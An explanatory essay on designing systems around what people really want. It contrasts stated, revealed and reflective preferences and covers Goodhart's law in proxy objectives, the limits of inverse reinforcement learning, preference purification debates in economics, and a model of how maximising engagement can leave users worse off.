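# Designing systems for what people want rather than what they say they want

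## How does what people want differ from what they say and what they do?

Preference-based design means building a system to satisfy preferences that its makers have measured or inferred. A video service does this when it ranks its catalogue by what each subscriber has watched, and an AI company does it when it trains a chatbot on users' ratings of its replies. Neither can observe directly what a person wants, so they rely on evidence such as what she clicks, what she says when asked and what she later regrets. These often conflict, and the designer has to decide which to count.

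Since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, economists have inferred people's preferences from their purchases. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) observes that economists usually also assume these preferences represent the buyer's true interests. In the 1960s, Warren Teitelman argued that a program should follow the user's intention even when the user typed the wrong command, a principle he named Do What I Mean. According to *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018), critics replied that his programs did what Teitelman meant rather than what the user meant.

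A woman signing up for a video service ticks documentaries as her interest. Most evenings she watches crime shows, often several episodes in a row, and the next morning she wishes she had slept. The tick is a stated preference, one that a person reports when asked, in a survey, a setting or plain words. Her viewing history is evidence of a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. Her reflective preference is what she would want after informed and careful thought. Her regret is weak evidence of that preference, since she is tired in the morning and may not be thinking carefully then either.

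People who write about social media often treat what users say they want as what they would choose after careful consideration. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), for example, describes stated preferences as proxies for those considered choices. Sometimes they are, but people can also state a preference without much thought, ticking a box as carelessly as they might play a video.

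### Why behaviour misleads

Impulse is the easiest distortion to see, and Beshears and colleagues illustrate it with a simple example. Suppose an action reduces satisfaction by 4 units now and increases it by 6 units one period later. A present-biased person gives full weight to immediate effects and only a fraction β of that weight to later ones. Let β be ½, with no further discounting. A day ahead, the loss and the gain are both in the future, so she values the action at −½·4 + ½·6 = +1 and plans to take it. When the moment comes, the loss is immediate, so she values it at −4 + ½·6 = −1 and declines.

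At noon, a subscriber would choose to switch off the television at eleven that night and sleep, but at eleven she chooses to watch another episode. Both choices reveal a preference, and we can't tell from her behaviour which one should count.

Inertia can also make what people do differ from what they want, even without temptation. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were enrolled at the same point. Because the companies had changed only the default, the higher enrollment doesn't show that workers wanted to save more. Autoplay is a similar default, since the next episode starts unless the viewer stops it.

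People can also choose only from the options available to them. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford retells an example that the economist George Akerlof published in 1970. A buyer would pay $14,000 for a sound used car and $10,000 for one with hidden defects, and the sellers of each will accept no less than those sums. She cannot tell the cars apart, so she offers $12,000 at most. The owners of sound cars refuse, only defective cars remain for sale, and she ends up buying one for $10,000. Judged by her purchase alone, she seems to prefer a defective car, although she wanted a sound one. A viewer who cannot judge a programme's quality until she has started it is in a similar position.

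Some choices are better evidence of what people want than others. New credit card holders pay about four times the fees that experienced holders pay, which looks much more like error than preference, so Beshears and colleagues give more weight to choices people make after long experience. But even choices free of error may not show what people want, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour, as Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

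Designers have known about most of these differences for years and still rely on behaviour. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, gives a plausible reason: behavioural data is simple, robust, finely detailed and available everywhere. A service records behaviour on every visit but rarely gets an answer to a survey.

### Why statements mislead

Stafford describes a man who insists that he loves classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), summarising earlier work in economics and marketing, reports that people's statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers. The subscriber may have ticked documentaries because she would like to be someone who watches them. That wish may be important, but it is a poor guide to what she will enjoy on a given night.

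Lyngs and colleagues note that what people say they want also varies with when they are asked, and may depend on whether the question presents the options as losses or gains. They see no obvious rule for choosing which answer to use, whether the most recent one or an average over a week or a year. People may not even have a settled preference before they are asked. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people in new situations often form their preferences as they reflect on them, in which case the questioner influences the answer.

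What people say they want can also rest on false beliefs. In surveys, American workers on average rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so a worker who says she prefers the employer's stock for safety is sincere but mistaken. People also mispredict their own behavior. At one company in the paper by Beshears and colleagues, two thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

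Economists have traditionally dismissed what people say they want, because saying it commits them to nothing. Beshears and colleagues think this goes too far, and their figures on smoking support them. In those figures, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year in a failed attempt. Cigarette sales alone would not reveal this wish to quit, though it is strong enough that people repeatedly act on it. People can also state a preference before they have a chance to act on it. A researcher can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she means to eat, but can observe her choice only at the table.

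Reflective preferences could correct the evidence from both what people say and what they do. Gabriel discusses a version of them as "informed preferences", what a person would want if she were rational and informed. Nobody observes these preferences, so the designer has to adjust the evidence she has, relying partly on her own judgement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, looking back from the end of some period, supports the course that events took, so choosing a different end date can change the result.

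### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers have to turn whatever evidence they pick into an objective, the quantity they build or train a system to increase. In a learning system, the objective is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for the system to maximize. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the one they care about. For example, a video service uses hours watched in place of how much its subscribers value the service.

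*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) represents the designer's real preferences over outcomes as a true reward function r\* and the machine's version of them as a proxy reward function r̂. The system selects the behaviour with the highest expected r̂, but r\* measures how much the designer values the outcome.

A nearly right r̂ often fails to produce nearly right results. The reason is usually called Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the point its familiar general form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to the benchmarks that AI companies use to compare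 models.

A worked example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, shows the mechanism. The designer of a content feed cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and she values their simple sum. Attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and costlier, and community wellbeing is extremely hard. She chooses the sum of revenue and engagement quality as her proxy and leaves the other two out. Suppose that the feed starts out strong on diversity and wellbeing, that the system raises the two measured quantities together, and that no quantity can fall below zero. The formula then gives these figures:

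| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy score | What the designer values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works, because the feed had neglected revenue and engagement quality, and raising them adds more value than it removes. A designer who tested her proxy at this stage would find that it tracked the real goal and would have good reason to trust it. Past the balanced point, each further gain removes more value than it adds. The final 1% rise in the proxy removes about 12% of what she values, and she ends up worse off than when she started.

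The system keeps going because the proxy doesn't penalize it for doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every unmeasured quantity ends up at its minimum. This happens because, as long as some diversity remains, the system can raise its score by trading a little of it for a little more revenue.

How much damage optimising a proxy does depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers a system that accepts only the outcomes with the highest proxy scores and keeps raising the cutoff. If extreme errors are more common than extreme merit, a growing share of outcomes pass the cutoff because the proxy has overrated them. Further optimisation becomes useless in what the paper calls the weak regime and harmful in the strong regime, where the expected value of the true goal falls as the cutoff rises.

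David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can fail, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. On a video service, the top-scoring programmes got there partly by luck (regressional). A link between viewing time and enjoyment that holds for ordinary evenings may fail for a six-hour binge (extremal). Autoplay can add hours without making any programme better (causal), and uploaders who learn the scoring rule can make videos to exploit it (adversarial). Only adversarial failure requires anyone to game the system. According to the paper, this literature shares the finding that the gap between the proxy and what people want widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. In a model by Marklund and colleagues, the danger comes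 from competent behaviour, while random or simple behaviour is safe.

### Satisfied preferences, felt satisfaction and a life that goes well

Even perfect measurement would require choosing what to measure. Lyngs and colleagues describe the main philosophical accounts of what makes a person's life go well. According to desire-satisfaction theories, her life goes well when she gets what she wants. For hedonists, it depends on how her experiences feel. According to objective-list theories, it depends on how much she has of certain things that are good for her, such as health, knowledge and friendship.

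In a single evening, the subscriber can get what she wants without enjoying it or benefiting from it. She wants a third episode and gets it, but she may be watching out of habit with half her attention. Even if she enjoys every minute, she may be losing sleep that her health and work depend on. Tech Policy Press' *It's time to rethink the assumptions* makes a similar point about a man scrolling through his feed, who acts on his immediate preference while the company looks only at what he consumes and for how long.

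Gabriel gives several reasons why satisfying people's preferences may not benefit them. People can want things that harm them because they are addicted or do not know the consequences. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has lived with deprivation and little hope may come to accept it and so ask for less. A system that faithfully satisfied that person's preferences would help keep them deprived. Even a fully informed person can still want something that is bad for them.

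Designing for wellbeing avoids some of these problems, and Gabriel thinks people disagree less about its core elements than one might expect. But it gives someone other than the user a say in what is good for her. An action such as stealing may also be in her interest and still be wrong.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that a reward function could, with minor modifications, encode revealed preferences, informed preferences or wellbeing, so an engineer can maximise "reward" without having decided which of these to serve. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems has roughly this problem. They say researchers justify their products by the good they do for users, yet have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. This criticism seems fair wherever a paper presents better predictions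 of clicks as better service to users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) gives a simple example of the difference between what people do and what they value. Two people may visit the same places but weigh the trouble of getting there against the pleasure of being there quite differently.

### The meeting at Gamaface

Lyngs and colleagues present the problem as a fictional meeting at Gamaface, a technology company whose augmented-reality platform suggests to 3 billion users, around the clock, what to do next. The chief executive asks three colleagues for a single metric that shows whether users are getting what they really want.

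Randy, the libertarian information architect, defends engagement, arguing that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm is right. To allow for addiction, he would add an occasional pop-up where users rate from 1 to 10 how far they are doing what they most want to do, given their options. Harald, the user researcher, would have users look back over a timeline of what they did and rate how closely each activity matched what their ideal self would do. The system would then minimise regret. Randy finds it disrespectful to override someone's present desires for the sake of an inferred ideal.

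The two proposals would produce different scores for the subscriber's evening. She may well answer 9 when Randy's pop-up appears at eleven, in the middle of an episode, but she may give the same hour a 3 when she sees Harald's timeline at breakfast. Randy assumes that an addicted user will admit in the moment that she would rather be doing something else, which is hard to do.

Nichola, the ethicist, distrusts regret too. A person who regrets a choice might have regretted the alternative even more, and someone with no regrets may have failed to imagine anything better. She suggests learning from similar users with more experience of life, or comparing users' circumstances with an account of a good life from psychologists, philosophers or a tradition the user chooses. Randy asks whether the company would then nudge everyone to marry because married people are happier on average.

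The satire resembles what Facebook did in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its product teams would stop aiming to help people find relevant content and aim instead at "more meaningful social interactions". The new metric reflected a view of the good life. Lyngs and colleagues think every metric does, and that few arguments decisively favour one as the best, though they consider some clearly worse than others, including clicks and time spent. They suggest letting users choose between systems built on Randy's, Harald's and Nichola's principles. Users would then make the decision instead of the company, but their choice would itself be a stated preference, and the savings-plan figures suggest that many would keep whichever system the company had made the default.

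## Can a system work out what someone wants by watching what they do?

The main technical method for inferring wants from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. A machine that only copied the person it watches would repeat her mistakes and have nothing to copy in situations she had never faced. For these reasons, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, researchers often prefer to learn the reward function when they want a machine to outperform people or work in new settings.

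### From choices to wants

Suppose a person decides each night whether to open a video app. The designer lists the possible states, such as the hour and how tired she is, the actions open to her, and how each action changes the state. The system then records what she does. The designer also assumes a rule for how her wants lead to choices, and the system searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely under that rule. Because actions have later effects, the value of opening the app at midnight includes tomorrow's tiredness as well as tonight's enjoyment.

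Early algorithms assumed that people choose well, and looked for the reward function under which the recorded behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers now allow for mistakes with a noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the more valuable of two options. At β = 0, she chooses at random. If one option is worth 1 unit more than the other, she takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

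Suppose she opens the app on 9 nights out of 10. In this model, the odds of opening it are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the value of opening the app minus the value of leaving it closed. The odds are 9 to 1, so β × gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the system infers a strong want. It can't determine β and the gap separately, because β = 1 with a gap of 2.2 gives the same odds as β = 4 with a gap of 0.55. If β is the same for all her choices, this matters little, because the system can still compare her wants. If she picks up a novel on 6 nights out of 10, β × gap for the novel is ln 1.5, or about 0.4, so the app appears to attract her more than five times as strongly as the novel.

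But a different model fits her nights equally well. Suppose she opens the app out of habit on 90% of nights, before she has thought about it, and on the other nights she deliberates and always declines. Both models give a probability of 0.9 to opening the app, so they assign the same probability to any record of her nights, and more data would not favour either. Yet she badly wants to watch in the first model and would rather not watch at all in the second. Some models of app users similarly divide each person into an impulsive and a reflective system.

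Suppose the company experiments by adding a ten-second delay before the app opens, and her use falls to 2 nights in 10. That would suggest the delay broke a habit, but the noisy-choice model can also explain the drop if she hates waiting. In that model, β × gap has fallen from 2.2 to ln 0.25, or about −1.4, so the wait lowered it by 3.6, which is more than the app was originally worth to her. The company's records can't rule this out, because they show when she opened the app but not why. Most people would find it absurd, but only because they already have beliefs about how much anyone minds a short wait.

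The noisy-choice model handles random mistakes well because they tend to average out. Habit and present bias push choices in the same direction every time, so the system infers a preference from a repeated error. Owain Evans and colleagues have built models that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. These models help when the designer knows which bias to look for.

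### Any want can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a system could learn if it assumed nothing about how rational a person is. To make the task as easy as possible, they suppose that the system already knows her policy, π, which is a complete description of what she would do in every possible state. A reward function R and a "planner" p, both hidden, produce this policy. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

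Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. The app user could therefore want sleep, entertainment or her own ruin and still behave exactly as she does.

This matters for a system that acts on what it infers. Its regret is how much worse its behaviour serves the person than the best possible behaviour would. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

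Scientists who face many theories that fit the same data usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They find that this preference leads to three absurd accounts, which they call degenerate pairs:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the app user |
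|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and acts by pure reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, every time |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

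The three degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy.

A sensible account would be longer. It might include how much she values sleep, how much she enjoys the programmes and how strong her habit is. It would also have to quantify her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account must include how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that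 a sensible account contains a good deal of information that is not in the behaviour, and they support this with examples.

Their most troubling result doesn't depend on the conjecture. They start with the sensible account, whatever it is, and reverse the sign of every reward. They then reverse the planner, so that it treats each reward function as if it were its negative. The two reversals cancel out, so the new account predicts the same behaviour. It is also barely longer than the old one, so we can't reject it by preferring simpler accounts. A system that adopted it would try to keep the app user awake, whereas the sensible account might lead the system to help her get to bed.

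There are technical ways to resist this. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a very short name, but only if she already knew which pair was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, and find that the degenerate pairs still count as simple. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three pairs in the table, but it allows mixtures of them and doesn't rule out reversing the signs.

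### What could break the tie

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is.

A designer might assume that the app user's choices on the nights when she deliberates show what she wants, which would settle the matter in favour of sleep. He might instead assume that people are nearly rational unless there is strong evidence otherwise, which favours the app. Some researchers have taken a middle course, starting with a noisy-choice planner and letting the system adjust it to fit systematic errors. A designer could also train the system on cases where he is confident about what people wanted, so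 that it learns how their wants turn into behaviour. All of these approaches are reasonable, but they rely on assumptions that the designer has to add to the data.

Looking inside the person's head might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But reading the code would help only if a variable labelled "cards" really represented the cards, and the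 brain doesn't label what its parts represent.

Inverse reinforcement learning is still useful when a task is well specified and people are good at it, because the assumption that they choose fairly well is then often close enough to the truth. It is least reliable for products like the video app, where the designer most needs to know whether frequent use reflects what people want or is a mistake. One alternative is an assistance game, in which a machine acts for a person while still uncertain about what she wants.

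### Taking the mistakes out of choices

Economists have had a similar argument about welfare. Their usual assumption that choices reveal people's true interests works only if the choices are consistent. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with cash, and only the description differed.

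Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Some choices plainly need correcting. Energy companies sell households the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often miss the cheapest one, though presumably none wanted to pay more. Purification also lets an adviser correct people while still deferring to them. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the "nudge", say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". By this they mean the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

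Economists have tried several ways to do this. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices made when something impaired the person's attention or reasoning, and draw conclusions only where the remaining choices agree. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They fit the answers with prospect theory, which describes how people really choose, weighing losses more than gains and distorting probabilities. They then remove the distortions, which leaves preferences that obey expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, prospect theory describes the patient's planner. The belief that expected utility theory is the right standard is a normative assumption that could not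 have come from the survey answers.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes a person is a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that removing the shell would reveal consistent preferences. But the mug experiment shows only that two valuations conflict, not whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no fact about which is right.

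They illustrate this with a character called Joe, who picks whichever food is at the front of a cafeteria counter, cream cake or fruit. They then imagine him as a "SuperReasoner", with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. He would know what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but no formula would tell him how to weigh one against the other. If his reasons leave the choice open, he makes no mistake by taking whichever food the display makes more tempting, so a person can reason perfectly and still choose inconsistently.

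Identifying the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking, which psychologists call System 2, does not help either. Infante and colleagues argue that no one has shown that slow thinking produces consistent preferences by itself. It evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and may mainly assist it. The same objection applies to any app that assumes its users' reflective choices are coherent.

### Hausman's reply, and Joe in front of the mirror

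Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, divides the critique of purified preferences into three claims and questions each: that these preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying them. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argues that we can then say Joe would prefer fruit without supposing that a perfectly rational agent lives inside him.

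In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden say that they meant an assumed capacity to reach consistent judgements by reasoning without error, not a literal agent. They think Hausman's example depends on assuming this capacity. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. In the cafeteria he weighs these things and chooses cake. Later, no longer hungry and seeing his waistline in the mirror, he weighs them differently and regrets it. If he had been unable to afford the cake, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. To call the cake a mistake, someone must decide that Joe's later judgement, rather than his earlier one, represents what he wants. Asking Joe which judgement reflects his true self won't settle it, since his answer may also depend on the situation he is in when asked.

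Infante and colleagues' reply is convincing for people whose considered judgements shift, like the subscriber who rates her viewing 9 at eleven at night and 3 at breakfast. It is less convincing for someone who says at noon, at midnight and the next morning that she wishes she would stop watching, and watches anyway, because her judgement stays the same and she acts against it. Infante and colleagues accept that a model of conflicting systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. A designer would therefore need to ask people at different times before concluding that their behaviour was a mistake.

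### Consistency without an inner agent

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification in another way. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which depends on how a person arrived at her attitudes, from structural rationality, which depends on whether her attitudes fit together. If a structurally rational person intends to stay healthy, and believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to her, she will intend to choose fruit. It doesn't matter whether she formed that intention by reasoning carefully or because a friend pointed out that her attitudes conflicted.

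On this view, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes met all such requirements but otherwise changed as little as possible. No inner agent needs to have produced them already. Beck recognises that one might ask why anyone should care about preferences the person doesn't have. He answers that they can be evidence about what is good for her, even if satisfying them is not itself what makes her life go well.

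A harder problem is that several equally small changes may each make the person in Beck's example consistent. She could choose the fruit, or she could give up some of her concern for health and keep the cake. Measuring which change is smaller would require weighing one attitude against another, the same difficulty SuperReasoner faced.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, develops this objection while granting that people ought to have consistent preferences. She considers someone choosing between three flats. Flat C is small, with a medium commute, and close to nature. Flat D is medium-sized, with a short commute, and far from nature. Flat E is large, with a long commute, and a medium distance from nature. Someone who prefers whichever flat is better on more features will prefer D to C, E to D and C to E, so their preferences form a cycle.

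She ought to break the circle and settle on a consistent ranking, but she could break it in three places, and her existing wants may not favour any of them. Thoma argues that until she chooses, what is best for her may have no precise answer. An economist or a recommender system that computes one is therefore making the decision for her. Either could avoid this by allowing gaps in the ranking, as Bernheim and Rangel do, but would then offer no guidance on many of the choices a designer wants help with.

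### Four principles in conflict

The debate has led to what Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call an impossibility result. Their 2022 paper, *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, identifies four axioms that economists have used to connect choice with welfare. *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (2023) states the axioms formally and defines a context as the features that influence a choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. For the app user, one context could be autoplay switched on and the other autoplay switched off.

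Under normative individualism, watching can be better for a viewer than sleeping only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context. Choice context-independence is the factual assumption that she chooses the same thing whether autoplay is on or off. Normative context-independence is the claim that if sleep is better for her with autoplay off, it is also better for her with autoplay on. Under consumer sovereignty, whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context.

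If she always chooses the same option, the axioms are consistent, because normative individualism implies that this option is better for her and the other two axioms follow. But suppose she watches when autoplay is on and sleeps when it is off. Consumer sovereignty implies that watching is better for her in the first context and sleeping is better in the second, while normative context-independence implies that what is better for her can't change with the context. We therefore have to reject at least one of these two axioms. Normative individualism doesn't determine which, because she chooses each option in some context.

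Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use the axioms to compare five approaches. Applied to the app user, they would work out roughly as follows:

| Approach | Axioms it keeps | What it would count as better for her |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel's choice-based framework | All four, after discarding ambiguous choices | No verdict, unless one of the choices is suspect |
| Sunstein and Thaler's behavioural paternalism | Normative individualism, normative context-independence | What she would choose without bias |
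| Harrison and Ross's quantitative intentional stance | Normative individualism, normative context-independence | What preferences estimated in a laboratory imply |
| Sugden's opportunity approach | Normative individualism, consumer sovereignty | Whatever she chooses at the time, so the service should keep both options open |
| Kahneman's experienced utility | Normative context-independence | Whichever gives her the better experience |

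Lecouteux and Mitrouchev doubt that Sunstein and Thaler really keep normative individualism, because the economist decides which influences are biases. The economist may consider autoplay irrelevant to a viewer's welfare while she sees it as a welcome invitation to relax. Her choices show that autoplay affects her, but not whether it should, which is the same gap that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

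The word "impossibility" is a little strong, because although the axioms conflict whenever choices depend on context, an economist can drop one and continue the analysis. The 2022 paper concludes more cautiously that a general strategy for recovering true preferences from inconsistent behaviour "might be impossible".

In a later version, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose replacing consumer sovereignty with a weaker principle, consumer autonomy, under which a choice can be authoritative only if the person knows about the irrelevant influences on it. If the app user doesn't realise that autoplay keeps her watching, her long evenings are poor evidence of what is good for her. Knowing isn't enough, though, since she may understand what autoplay does and still be unable to stop. On their approach, a video service would try to show her how autoplay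 affects her viewing instead of guessing what she would have chosen without it.

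## Why can maximising engagement leave users worse off when the designer means well?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that wants only to benefit its users. Critics of social media often blame its business model, since a company that sells advertising earns more when people watch for longer, but the company in this paper doesn't have that motive. It can't observe how much its users benefit, so it maximises engagement, the measured use of its product, assuming that people stay only as long as they want to. In the model, the company can keep increasing engagement until its users gain nothing from the product.

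They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach.

### Two selves and a stream of videos

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user as two decision-makers. Her deliberate self thinks ahead, while her impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four numbers then describe a session on a video app:

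- v, the value of an average video to her deliberate self
- W, the outside option, or what she would gain by spending the same time elsewhere, for example asleep
- q, the span, or the chance after each video that her deliberate self still wants another
- p, the "moreishness", or the chance that a video hooks her impulsive self, so that she starts the next one without deciding to

At first she wants to watch, and each video brings her v and costs her W, a net gain of v − W. After each video there is a chance of 1 − q that she has had enough, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. From then on, more videos are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when one fails to hook her. The chance of exactly one extra video is p(1 − p), the chance of exactly two is p²(1 − p), and so on, which averages p/(1 − p) extra videos. Each of them costs her W. Adding the two phases together gives:

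Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Her deliberate self foresees all this when deciding whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she wants five videos on average. The company then makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Utility |
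|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 5 | – | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The company sees her sessions double in length but doesn't see her utility fall from 5 to 0. As long as she gains anything from the app, the company can make the videos slightly more moreish, and she will stay longer and still come back. A company seeking longer sessions will therefore stop only when her gain reaches zero. If it goes any further, she quits "cold turkey", which would puzzle a company that had seen her engagement rise with every earlier change. The damage also speeds up as p rises. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 adds one extra video, and so does raising it from 0.8 to 0.83.

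In this model, the user is never worse off than if she had stayed away, but she is worse off than she would have been with the original videos, which the company could have kept showing her.

### Why longer sessions are ambiguous

The company could also have lengthened her sessions by offering videos that held her genuine interest for longer. She watches nine videos on average when p = 0 and q = 8/9, and she wants all nine, so her utility is 9. She also watches nine on average when p = 0.8 and q = 0.8, but her utility is 1.

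An analyst can't generally tell these cases apart by looking at how session lengths vary around the average, because p and q affect session length in exactly the same way. Suppose that v = 4 and W = 1. An app with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 has an average session of six videos, and so does an app with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8. Sessions of any given length are also equally common on both apps. But the first app gives her a utility of 14, and the second gives her 2.

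In an A/B test, a company shows each user one of two versions of its product, chosen at random, and keeps the version that does better. If users have longer sessions with the new version, the company can infer from the random assignment that the new version caused the increase, but not that users wanted to spend the extra time.

### When engagement is a good guide

Engagement and utility sometimes rise together. If nothing is moreish and the company finds videos with both a higher value and a longer span, sessions lengthen because users get more out of them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

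The equal-value condition is needed because engagement can mislead even without an impulsive self. A poor instructional series may take ten videos to teach what a good one teaches in two. Suppose p = 0 and W = 1. Content with v = 2 and q = 0.8 gives a session of five videos and a utility of 5. Content with v = 1.3 and q = 0.9 gives a session of ten videos and a utility of 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the more engaging content gives lower utility, it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value.

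The videos that hook people are often also the ones they enjoy, so moreish content isn't always bad for users. If the value of a video in the first example rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, the user's utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where she watches more than 14 videos at a sitting. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of the content feed, an early test of the measure would be misleading, because utility rises at first.

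### What a little more data could reveal

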